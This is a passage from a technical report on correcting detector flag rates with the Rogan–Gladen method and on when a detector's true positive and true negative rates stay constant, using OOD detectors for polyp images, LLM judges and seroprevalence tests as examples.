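The developers could instead use their labels on a random sample of deployment data and count the events directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two options, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled data. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than direct counting at even one event rate. At 0.90, it is more precise only for event rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. A monitoring team has a stronger reason to use the correction, because it can reuse one validation set for every later window as long as TPR and TNR stay the same, while direct counting needs new labels each time.

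### When the event is rare

A dispute from early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a small uncertainty in TNR can make an estimate unreliable. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and it implied that the virus killed a much smaller share of those infected than other estimates suggested.

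*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalysed the survey's data. The survey's first report relied on a validation set in which 399 of 401 people without antibodies had tested negative. That is a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would produce about 17 false positives among the 3,330 people surveyed. But because the validation set contained only two false positives, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate extends to about 1.8%. At that rate there would be about 60 false positives, more than the total number of positive tests in the survey.

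Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian model treats the prevalence and both test rates as unknown and finds the combinations that fit all the counts. Its 95% interval for the prevalence, before any demographic adjustment, is 0% to 1.8%. They stress that nobody thinks the infection rate was zero. The survey's figures could have been right, but the data didn't provide strong evidence for them.

Two other papers reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found that the data could not rule out a prevalence of 0%, and calculated that lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point would raise the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) attributed the problem to a specificity estimate too imprecise to separate true positives from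 false ones.

More validation data might seem to solve the problem. The survey's final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combined 18 assessments of the test. This narrowed the interval for specificity to between 99.2% and 99.7%, and the unweighted prevalence to between 0.7% and 1.8%. However, combining assessments in this way assumes that the test has the same error rates in all of them. Gelman and Carpenter examined an earlier version with 13 specificity studies and 3 sensitivity studies, and noted that the results were inconsistent with constant error rates. When they let the rates vary between studies, the interval depended heavily on how much variation they considered plausible:

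| Analysis | Validation data | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple variance formula | 399 of 401 negatives, 103 of 122 positives | 0.2%–2.1% |
| Adjusted interval | The same | 0%–2.1% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, constant rates | The same | 0%–1.8% |
| Final version of the survey, constant rates | 18 assessments | 0.7%–1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, rates may vary widely | 16 studies | 0%–16% |
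| Gelman and Carpenter, rates may vary moderately | 16 studies | 0.1%–2.1% |

The first two rows apply this section's formulas to the original counts. For the original data, only the simple formula gives an interval that excludes zero, and it is the least reliable of the three methods when there are only two false positives. The upper limit is as high as 16%, even though only 1.5% of tests were positive, because three studies provide very little information about how much sensitivity varies. The model therefore allows for the possibility that the test missed most infections in this survey.

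The running example has the same problem if the event is rare. At an event rate of 1%, the uncertainty in the measured TNR alone gives the estimated event rate a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so the interval would include zero even if the window contained a million images. To exclude zero, the developers would need either about 2,500 validation negatives and a very long window, or a detector with fewer false alarms.

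### From the event rate to the model's accuracy

The hospital probably cares more about how often the polyp outlines are right than about how many images are OOD. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate this with an event tree, a diagram that engineers use in fields such as nuclear safety to list the possible outcomes of an event and their probabilities. Their simplest tree first splits images into familiar and OOD, then splits each group into correct and incorrect predictions. To use it:

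1. Before deployment, measure the detector's TPR and TNR. Also measure the model's accuracy on familiar images and on a labelled set of OOD images.
2. During deployment, keep the most recent verdicts in a queue. When a new verdict arrives, drop the oldest.
3. Calculate the flag rate in the queue, and correct it to get the share of images that are OOD (the shift rate).
4. Multiply each of the two accuracies by the share of images it applies to, and add the results.
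5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as images arrive.

Suppose the model is right on 90% of familiar images and 50% of OOD images. With the estimated shift rate of 0.10, the expected accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86

If the shift rate rose to 0.50, the expected accuracy would fall to 0.70, and the hospital could calculate this without labelling any new images.

The standard error of 0.015 in the shift rate changes the expected accuracy by only 0.006, because the chance of a correct outline differs by 0.40 between the two groups of images. The accuracy on OOD images is a larger source of error. In the polyp study, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74 depending on which outside collection the images came from. With these values in place of 0.50, the expected accuracy would range from 0.84 to 0.88 at a shift rate of 0.10, and from 0.62 to 0.82 at a shift rate of 0.50. Correcting the flag rate cannot narrow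 this range, because the detector indicates only that an image is OOD, not which kind of OOD image it is.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest replacing the single OOD group with several groups that have different expected accuracies, perhaps defined by the detector's score, but they leave this for future work. Using several groups would require labelled images for each one and a detector that can tell them apart.

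### Choosing the window length

A longer window gives a more precise estimate but takes longer to reflect a change. The table shows both effects for the running example. The last column assumes that the shift rate suddenly jumps from 10% to 50%, and gives the average estimate after 250 more images:

| Window | Standard error at a shift rate of 10% | 95% interval | Average estimate 250 images after the jump |
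|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 0.041 | 0.02–0.18 | 50% |
| 1,000 images | 0.015 | 0.07–0.13 | 20% |
| 10,000 images | 0.009 | 0.08–0.12 | 11% |

Lengthening the window reduces the standard error by less and less, and never below 0.008, because a longer window doesn't reduce the errors in the measured TPR and TNR. These errors are the same in every window, so averaging many windows doesn't remove them.

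Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. Subtracting one window's estimate from another's cancels the false positive rate and leaves the difference in flag rates divided by J. If the flag rate rises from 0.135 to 0.220, the shift rate has risen by about 10 percentage points, even if the TNR is slightly different from 0.95, as long as it is the same in both windows.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend choosing the window's length to suit the decision. A system that must stop as soon as the risk becomes too high needs a short window, while a hospital deciding whether a system is worth keeping can use a long one. They also mention giving recent verdicts more weight, but didn't test this. The estimate is unreliable until the first window is full, so they suggest starting with a pilot study.

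The standard errors in the table assume independent images. If a window of 1,000 images had the same design effect as the validation positives, 7.8, it would carry as much information as about 128 independent images, and its standard error would be 0.036 rather than 0.015. A rise in a hospital's estimate from 10% to 15% between two such windows would be weak evidence of a real change.

### Tests on five datasets

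Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on polyp images and four general image collections. For each one, they trained a model on images from some sources and treated the remaining sources as OOD. They then tried up to six detectors and used the one with the highest balanced accuracy:

| Dataset | What differs between sources | Balanced accuracy of best detector | J | Model accuracy, familiar test images | Model accuracy, OOD images |
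|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | Wildlife camera | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| NICO++ | Setting, such as grass or water | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Office-31 | Type of camera | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Office-Home | Style, such as clip art or product photos | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.11–0.30 |
| Polyps | Medical centre and equipment | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.33–0.74 |

They simulated deployment by mixing familiar and OOD images at known shift rates, and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. The estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. As a baseline, they used the model's validation accuracy on familiar images, whatever the shift rate. The event tree was usually no better than this baseline at low shift rates, but at higher rates its errors were often at least ten times smaller.

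The baseline is easy to beat at high shift rates because it ignores the OOD images. For the wildlife cameras, it predicts an accuracy of 0.87 even when half the images are OOD and the true accuracy is about 0.61. The comparison shows that accounting for shift is much better than ignoring it, which is useful to know because many developers ignore it. It doesn't show that the estimates are precise enough for a particular decision. An error of 0.1 could easily be larger than the difference in accuracy between a polyp system that is safe to use and one that isn't.

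The method did less well where the OOD sources differed from each other. In Office-Home, the model was right on 40% of familiar images, 30% of product photos and only 11% of clip art. An estimate based on clip art would therefore underestimate the model's accuracy on product photos. The polyp images had the same problem.

Grouping images into batches usually made the detectors more accurate, but it didn't always improve the accuracy estimates. For Office-Home, the estimates became worse because the model's accuracy on a batch was harder to predict from other sources than its accuracy on a single image.

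Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also simulated detectors to see how good a detector has to be. They varied TPR and TNR from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used every combination with a balanced accuracy above 0.5. When the balanced accuracy was above about 0.75, the error in the estimated shift rate was typically no more than 0.1. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable if half the images are OOD, but it would be as large as the shift rate in the running example.

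These simulated detectors flagged every OOD image with the same fixed probability and passed every familiar image with another. Their TPR and TNR were therefore constant by construction, so this part of the study can't test whether constancy is a reasonable assumption. It measures only the error that remains when the assumption is true. (The study also checked how well the real detectors' rates carried over from one OOD source to another.)

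### Adding costs to the tree

When a flag sends an image to a clinician, the tree needs another level for the detector's verdict. With the running example's rates, a shift rate of 0.10, and model accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50, it looks like this:

| Image | Verdict | Share of images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Not flagged | 85.5% | 76.95% | 8.55% |
| Familiar | Flagged | 4.5% | 4.05% | 0.45% |
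| OOD | Flagged | 9.0% | 4.50% | 4.50% |
| OOD | Not flagged | 1.0% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The table assumes that the model is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged images of the same type. This may be false, since a detector might flag the strangest OOD images, which are also the hardest to outline. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore measure the model's accuracy separately for each combination of image type and detector verdict.

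Multiplying each outcome's probability by its cost and adding the results gives the expected cost per patient. At the polyp study's illustrative prices, the system in the table costs about $1,363 per patient, compared with $1,489 for the same model without the detector and $1,925 for full manual review.

The study's cost estimates were close to the true costs for the system with a detector, but much too low at high shift rates for the system without one. The study also found that improving the detector would reduce costs more than improving the model's accuracy by the same amount, which could help a team decide where to spend its development time.

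The study's break-even shift rate without a detector, about 40%, depends heavily on the source of the OOD images. At these prices, a model without a detector is cheaper than manual review only if its overall accuracy is above about 79%. The polyp model is 87% accurate on familiar images. Its overall accuracy would fall below 79% at a shift rate of about 15% if all the OOD images were like the hardest outside collection, and at about 63% if they were like the easiest. A hospital that relied on the average figure could keep using the system well after it had become more expensive than manual review.

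## When the rates can stay constant, and how errors spread when they do not

The Rogan–Gladen correction turned 135 flags in 1,000 images into an estimate that 10% of the images were OOD, using a TPR and a TNR that the developers had measured on other images. That is valid if, for positives and negatives alike:

P(flag | true class) in deployment = P(flag | true class) in validation

This condition is the constancy assumption (the vertical bar means "given"). It allows any number of positives in deployment, as long as each is as likely to be flagged as a validation positive was. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) call it confusion-matrix stability in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, and biostatisticians call it transportability.

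*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a guide to choosing LLM judges, takes the textbook view that the two rates stay stable when the class ratio changes. That is true if nothing else changes. Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators normally use the same judge and the same prompt on both datasets, but an unchanged detector isn't enough either. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show why by splitting the rate into two factors:

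P(flag | class) = sum over all inputs of P(flag | input) × P(input | class)

The first factor depends only on the detector, so it stays fixed unless someone changes the software or the threshold. The second describes what positives or negatives look like, which the developers don't control.

### Why a change in the event rate does no harm

Under label shift, the proportion of each class changes but P(input | class) does not, so the detector's true positive and true negative rates stay constant. For example, if the hospital uses the same unfamiliar camera in more rooms, OOD images become more common but look the same as before.

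Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the class causes the features that the detector uses, or the reverse. A disease causes its symptoms, so an epidemic can multiply the number of patients without changing the symptoms they have, and constant rates are plausible. With toxic comments, the words cause readers to find a comment toxic. If people start to write differently, the mix of comments within the toxic class can change too, so there is no particular reason to expect a constant true positive rate.

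### Holding the meaning of a flag constant instead

Many estimation methods instead assume that P(event | verdict) stays constant. In the validation set, 78% of flagged images and 2.1% of unflagged ones were OOD. Applying these shares to the deployment window gives 135 × 0.783 + 865 × 0.021, or about 123 OOD images, but the window contains 100. The estimate is too high because one in six validation images was OOD, compared with one in ten in the window. The estimated share of OOD images can only range from 2.1%, if the detector flags nothing, to 78%, if it flags everything.

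Lee and colleagues compare five estimators by what each one holds constant. The last two columns here apply them to the running example, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95 in both validation and deployment:

| Estimator | What it assumes | Estimate when the event rate is 10% | Estimate when it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flag rate | Flags are as common as events | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| Event rate in the validation set | The event rate has not changed | 16.7% | 16.7% |
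| Flag rate plus the average validation error | False alarms and misses differ by the same share of cases | 11.0% | 3.4% |
| Shares of positives among flags and passes | A verdict means the same as before | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | TPR and TNR have not changed | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine a few human labels with many machine labels, uses the third estimator. It works well when the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases in question, but a validation set with a deliberately chosen share of positives is not a random sample.

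*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an example of how label shift changes what a verdict means. The system answers a request only if a guardrail accepts it. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of the old acceptance rule fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the exact new event rate restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changed but the inputs did not, the inputs gave no basis for reweighting.

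### What it costs to choose wrongly

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. In two simulations, the distribution of scores within each class stayed fixed while the share of positives rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, the meaning of each score stayed fixed while the distribution of scores changed. Their methods use the whole range of scores instead of a single threshold, but the assumptions are the same:

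| What really stayed constant | Classifier | True share of positives | Estimate, assuming constant classes | Estimate, assuming constant meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Meaning of each score | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Meaning of each score | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

The right assumption gave a good estimate even with the weak classifier. The wrong one did little damage with the strong classifier but ruined the estimate with the weak one. Wrongly assuming that a score keeps the same meaning pulls the estimate towards the old event rate, while wrongly assuming that each class keeps the same score distribution exaggerates every change in the scores.

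Wu and Resnick then estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on three platforms during 2022, using labels for comments from August 2021. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under one assumption and more toxic under the other. The toxicity classifier also changed in May 2022 and began giving lower scores. Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on the old labels, but the estimates that assumed constant classes still dropped sharply when the version changed. Real toxicity probably didn't drop that week, so they consider constant meaning the better assumption for this task.

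The way developers select cases for labelling can break the constancy assumption before deployment. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95, and developers label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged images from a stream with an event rate of 10%. They would find about 339 positives, 333 of them flagged, and 661 negatives, 494 of them unflagged, which gives a measured TPR of 0.98 and TNR of 0.75. To recover the true rates, they would have to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of the stream.

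### Experiments that hold the detector's behaviour fixed

Lee and colleagues reused their simulated judge on a test set in which half the answers were correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across that range, but the estimators that need an unchanged event rate did not.

Landesberg and Narayan repeated the comparison with real verdicts, using GPT-4o-mini to judge 9,999 pairs of chatbot responses with human preferences. Their own method, CJE, estimates how the judge's score relates to the true label and assumes that this relationship stays constant. The test set had about 51% positives. When the calibration set had 30%, CJE's estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it had 70%, the estimate was 0.14 too high. The mean bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007. With no shift, CJE was much more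 precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. A monitoring team expects the event rate to change, so it has good reason to accept Rogan–Gladen's lower precision.

Neither experiment tests whether the rates are constant in practice. The simulation gave the judge the same two rates in both datasets. Landesberg and Narayan changed only how many cases of each class went into the calibration set, which doesn't change what the cases within each class are like. Wu and Resnick note that earlier researchers tested these methods in the same way, by drawing a fixed number of positives and negatives from a labelled dataset and then randomly removing some of either class to get the event rate they wanted. Such experiments confirm the algebra, but they can't show whether next month's positives will resemble the validation positives.

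Lee and colleagues call the assumption that the rates stay constant mild and realistic, but they acknowledge among their limitations that it may fail if length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently across datasets. Datasets often differ in these features. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies heavily on the assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, measured the model's sensitivity and specificity on 164 pairs, and applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that both rates are constant across all those pairs as a limitation.

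### TPR is an average over kinds of positive

Suppose somebody sorts the 200 validation positives by how strange they look. There are 160 obvious shifts, of which the detector caught 157 (0.98), and 40 subtle ones, of which it caught 23 (0.58). The overall TPR is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

- 80% obvious, 20% subtle: 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90
- 20% obvious, 80% subtle: 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.66

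The detector catches each kind at the same rate in both mixes. If the hospital replaces its least familiar camera with one that is only slightly unfamiliar, the overall TPR can fall from 0.90 to 0.66 without any change to the software.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives how TPR changes between agents for judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. It assumes that the judge treats a given kind of trajectory the same way whichever agent produced it. The judge's TPR can still differ between agents, because they produce different mixes of trajectories. The change in TPR equals the covariance, across validation positives, between how much more common each kind has become and how often the judge recognises it. TPR therefore stays the same if the judge recognises all kinds equally well, or if the kinds that become more common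 are no easier or harder to recognise than average.

A detector's rates can differ greatly between kinds of input. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, in which a GPT-4o judge recognised 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories but only 36% among the longest third. They caution that length may not be the cause. In their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, they corrected every agent's score with the same true positive and true negative rates. The estimated success rates were off by up to 0.245, and the resulting ranking of the agents was wrong in all 250 repetitions.

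Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve this. If three calls were independent, the majority verdict would be correct for 96% of the short successes but only 30% of the long ones. The gap would grow from 52 to 66 percentage points, so the overall TPR would depend even more on the mix of short and long successes.

Sometimes the experimenters choose the mix of errors themselves. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted eight types of error into records of AI agents working with electronic health records, and measured J, which here is how much more often six LLM judges flagged the faulty record than the correct original. When the judges could see the agent's actions and the data it received, J was 0.81 for errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged and 0.68 for errors that changed it. Wrongly reported clinical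 values were the hardest to catch. The test set had 60 examples of most types of error but only 18 wrong doses, and any overall figure depends on that mix. The same judges would miss a larger share of the errors made by an agent that mostly misreported values.

### TNR is an average too

Negatives also come in different kinds, and they can drift. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a TNR of 0.95. If the lens slowly gets dirty and the mean score rises by 0.36 standard deviations, TNR falls to 0.90 and the number of false alarms doubles, even though no image has become OOD.

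If the dirt raises the scores of OOD images by the same amount, and their scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, TPR rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and J stays at 0.85. Someone who tracked only J would see no change, even though the hospital's estimate of the event rate would rise from 10% to 16%.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found signs that the false positive rate of an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims varied with the kind of prompt. Six language models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt. Across all 288 responses the scorer did well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.916 and a false positive rate of 11%. But the false positive rate was 1 in 38 under one kind of prompt and 7 in 21 under another. With so few cases, a statistical test could not rule out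 that all six rates were equal, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a team that relied on the pooled rate would be assuming that there is no gap or that the mix of prompts will not change.

If developers can tell the kinds apart in deployment, they can apply the correction to each kind separately and need only assume that the rates are constant within each kind. This takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. The groups that met this requirement covered an average of 21% of an agent's trajectories with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800.

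### Why out-of-distribution detectors are a hard case

Patients who should test positive for a disease all have that disease, whereas OOD images share only their difference from the training data and can differ from one another in unlimited ways. The next unfamiliar camera may not have existed when the developers measured TPR. The detector is there to catch new kinds of distribution shift, so it would be odd to assume that all future shifts will resemble the four cameras in the validation set. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that their accuracy and risk estimates will be poor if the detector catches some kinds of OOD data more often than others.

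Improving the system can make this worse. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues count flagged images that the model gets wrong as a small benefit, because developers can add them to the training data. Images of that kind then become in-distribution. The kinds that remain OOD will tend to be the ones the detector missed, so the TPR measured on the old positives will be too high.

A constant TNR is easier to defend than a constant TPR, because negatives usually resemble the training data. But if the event to be detected is an unfamiliar camera, blurred images from familiar cameras still count as negatives, and they lower TNR. If the event is any image that looks unlike the training data, those blurred images count as a new kind of positive and affect TPR instead.

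### How far the estimate moves

Let r be the true event rate, and suppose that TPR and TNR have changed since validation. The flag rate now depends on the new rates, but the hospital doesn't know them, so it still subtracts the old false positive rate and divides by the old J. If the rates had not changed, this would give r on average. The error is what remains:

error = [r × change in TPR − (1 − r) × change in TNR] / J

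This is also the formula that Ameur and colleagues prove for agents. In the running example r is 0.10 and J is 0.85:

- TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.66. The error is 0.10 × (−0.24) / 0.85 = −0.028, so the estimate is 0.072.
- TNR falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The error is −0.90 × (−0.05) / 0.85 = +0.053, so the estimate is 0.153.

The fall in TPR is nearly five times as large as the fall in TNR, but it causes about half the error. One point of TNR has (1 − r) / r times the effect of one point of TPR, which is 9 times at an event rate of 10% and 99 times at 1%:

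| True event rate | Estimate after TPR falls to 0.66 | Estimate after TNR falls to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 35.9% | 52.9% |

An accurate true negative rate matters more than an accurate true positive rate when estimating how often a rare event occurs. At an event rate of 1%, a five-percentage-point fall in the true negative rate makes the event look almost seven times as common as it is.

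The confidence interval does not show this error, because it covers only sampling error. After the fall in TNR, the 95% interval from a window of 1,000 images would run from about 0.12 to 0.18, which excludes the true rate of 0.10. A longer window would narrow the interval around the wrong value. In the four-agent benchmark, 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time.

The two errors can also cancel. At an event rate of 10%, a 24-point fall in TPR and a 2.7-point fall in TNR would together leave the estimate at 10%, so a correct estimate isn't evidence that either rate has stayed constant.

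Comparisons over time have the same problem. If TNR falls between two windows, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.153, which looks like a real increase in OOD images. Crayton found a similar effect when comparing two prompts. According to the automatic scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often when the user expressed certainty than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. When another language model relabelled the same responses, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero.

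A team that doubts the rates have stayed constant can at least calculate how much its estimate would change if they differed. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026) does this for medical studies with misclassified outcomes by adding a parameter for the difference between the validation study and the main study, then repeating the analysis with several values of it. In the hospital example, if TPR could be anywhere between 0.72 (the rate for the hardest camera) and 0.98 (the rate for the easiest), and TNR anywhere between 0.93 and 0.97, a flag rate of 0.135 is compatible with event rates from 7% to 15%, before accounting for sampling error.

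### When the detector is a safeguard

The fall in TPR matters more than the fall in TNR if the detector's main purpose is to stop bad outputs. Out of 1,000 images, 100 of them OOD, a detector misses 10 OOD images with a TPR of 0.90 and 34 with a TPR of 0.66. If the polyp model is right on half of the OOD images, the number of wrong outlines on unflagged OOD images rises from 5 to 17. The fall in TNR to 0.90 adds 45 false alarms, which waste clinicians' time but let no extra errors through.

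At the polyp study's illustrative prices, and with the model right on 90% of familiar images, the fall in TPR adds about $42 to the cost per patient and the fall in TNR adds about $32. The fall in TPR therefore costs more, even though it distorts the estimate of the polyp model's accuracy less. Both distortions are small, since the true accuracy is 0.86 and the estimate would be 0.87 after the fall in TPR and 0.84 after the fall in TNR.

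A fall in TPR is also harder to notice than a fall in TNR, which gives clinicians more alerts, so somebody will probably complain. When TPR falls to 0.66, the number of flags drops from 135 to 111, so the estimated number of OOD images falls and the model's estimated accuracy rises.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from a company's LLM judge, which checked conversations between customers and AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction could not account for these defects, because when the flag rate is zero, its estimate of the defect rate is zero or negative for any detector better than chance.

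## How much measured rates change between validation and deployment

If the detector's TNR fell from 0.95 to 0.90, the hospital would estimate that 15% of its images were OOD when the true share was 10%. To find out whether changes of this size are common, researchers would ideally measure one detector twice, at the same threshold, on labelled data from before and after deployment. Labels are scarce after deployment, so most of the evidence comes from comparing existing labelled data from different sources, such as images from different cameras, answers from different language models, or patients from different hospitals. These comparisons show how far the rates move when the source of the data changes, but they are weaker evidence of how often changes that large occur in deployment.

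### Out-of-distribution detectors

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues took their best detector for each of the five datasets in the event-tree study, estimated its TPR from some sources of OOD images, and compared the estimate with its TPR on the other sources.

| Dataset | J of the best detector | Error in TPR on other OOD sources |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.80 | Low at every batch size |
| CCT | 0.78 | Low at every batch size |
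| Office-31 | 0.78 | Large for single images |
| Polyps | 0.50 | Moderate, and smaller for larger batches |
| Office-Home | 0.22 | High at every batch size |

So the TPR carried over reliably in only two of the five datasets. The errors in TNR were fairly low overall, but this was an easy test. In NICO++, Office-31 and Office-Home, the familiar images used for training, validation and testing all came from one source, and two random samples from one source should give similar TNRs. The low errors therefore don't show whether the TNR would hold if the familiar images changed after deployment, for example because the camera lens got dirty.

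The study doesn't report how the thresholds were set. It mentions OOD groups "used to calibrate" the detectors, so the threshold may have changed from one comparison to the next.

An error in TPR also changes the estimated shift rate more when J is low. At a true shift rate of 50%, overstating the TPR by 0.10 would lower the estimate by about 6 percentage points with the NICO++ detector and by about 23 with the Office-Home detector.

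Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mention recent evidence that many OOD detectors generalise poorly across types and severities of shift, but say they "did not observe this" on their own benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with the errors on Office-Home, or with those on single images in Office-31. Their summary of the results more carefully says that the most accurate detectors often generalised best. But the Office-31 detector was about as accurate as the one for CCT, and its TPR on single images generalised poorly.

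How the images are grouped may explain part of the difference. The study lists 65 test domains for CCT but only two groups of OOD images, so each group probably mixes many wildlife cameras, and an average over many cameras is fairly stable. Each of the two OOD groups in Office-31 comes from one type of camera. NICO++ also has single-setting groups, but its best detector uses the classifier's confidence, and the classifier did about equally badly in all five settings. The best detector for Office-31 uses a separate model of what images look like, which could respond quite differently to a webcam and a good camera even though the classifier fails on both.

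The evidence of poor generalisation comes from the same research group. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) analysed several popular detectors and found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift isn't necessarily the best for another. This finding is about thresholds rather than rates at a fixed threshold, but it matters for a deployed detector because a threshold that separates heavily blurred images from normal ones may be too high to catch lightly blurred ones.

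One study concludes that a monitor should predict the size of the model's error instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers fitted such a predictor on artificially altered images and tested it on real shifts. For polyps, it predicted the overlap between the drawn and true outlines with an average error of 0.03. A hospital could use these predictions to estimate accuracy without a TPR or TNR, but it would have to assume that the relation between the score and the error stays constant.

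TPR can vary widely between kinds of shift. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tests a detector on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The detector flagged 1,184 of 1,400 shifted cases, a TPR of 0.85. There were 200 cases of each kind of shift, and it flagged every case with a changed camera, 85% of those with a changed instruction and 61% of those with a changed layout of objects. The Wilson intervals for cameras (0.98–1.00) and layouts (0.54–0.67) are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

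The detector most often missed changed layouts, which were also the least harmful kind of shift. The robot failed in 27.5% of those cases, compared with 77.5% of the cases with a changed camera. If the detector is equally likely to flag failures and successes within each kind, it would flag about 80% of the cases across both groups, but about 90% of the failures. The low figure for layouts may therefore be somewhat less worrying for developers who care mainly about failures. A bigger concern is that the detector learned from labelled examples of shifted cases, because a new kind of shift might be harder to detect than any of these seven. A simple distance-based detector that used no such examples had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the detector that did.

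### LLM judges

An LLM judge gives a yes-or-no verdict in response to a fixed prompt, so it has no numerical threshold that could differ between two sets of data. This makes it easier to attribute a change in its rates to the answers it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the rates of two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

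The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and included 1,290 in mathematics and 717 in biology. Each judge saw a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true label. The event is again a correct answer, so TPR is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Fiedler estimated the rates from a random third of the questions:

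| Subject | Judge | TPR, Gemma 3 | TPR, Qwen | TNR, Gemma 3 | TNR, Qwen | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

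In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same rates when judging Gemma 3's answers as when judging Qwen's. In biology, J was lower for Gemma 3's answers than for Qwen's, by 0.29 with Mistral Large as the judge and by 0.35 with Gemma 4 31B, and both 95% intervals were well away from zero. Most of the difference came from TPR, since both judges rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's.

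Two judges had the same TPR on Gemma 3's answers, so the cause is probably in the answers. The judges assessed the reasoning, while the labels recorded only whether the final letter was right. Gemma 3 may sometimes have given the right letter with reasoning that didn't support it. If so, some of these "errors" occurred because the judges were assessing something different from what the labels recorded.

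#### A comparison with the wrong sign

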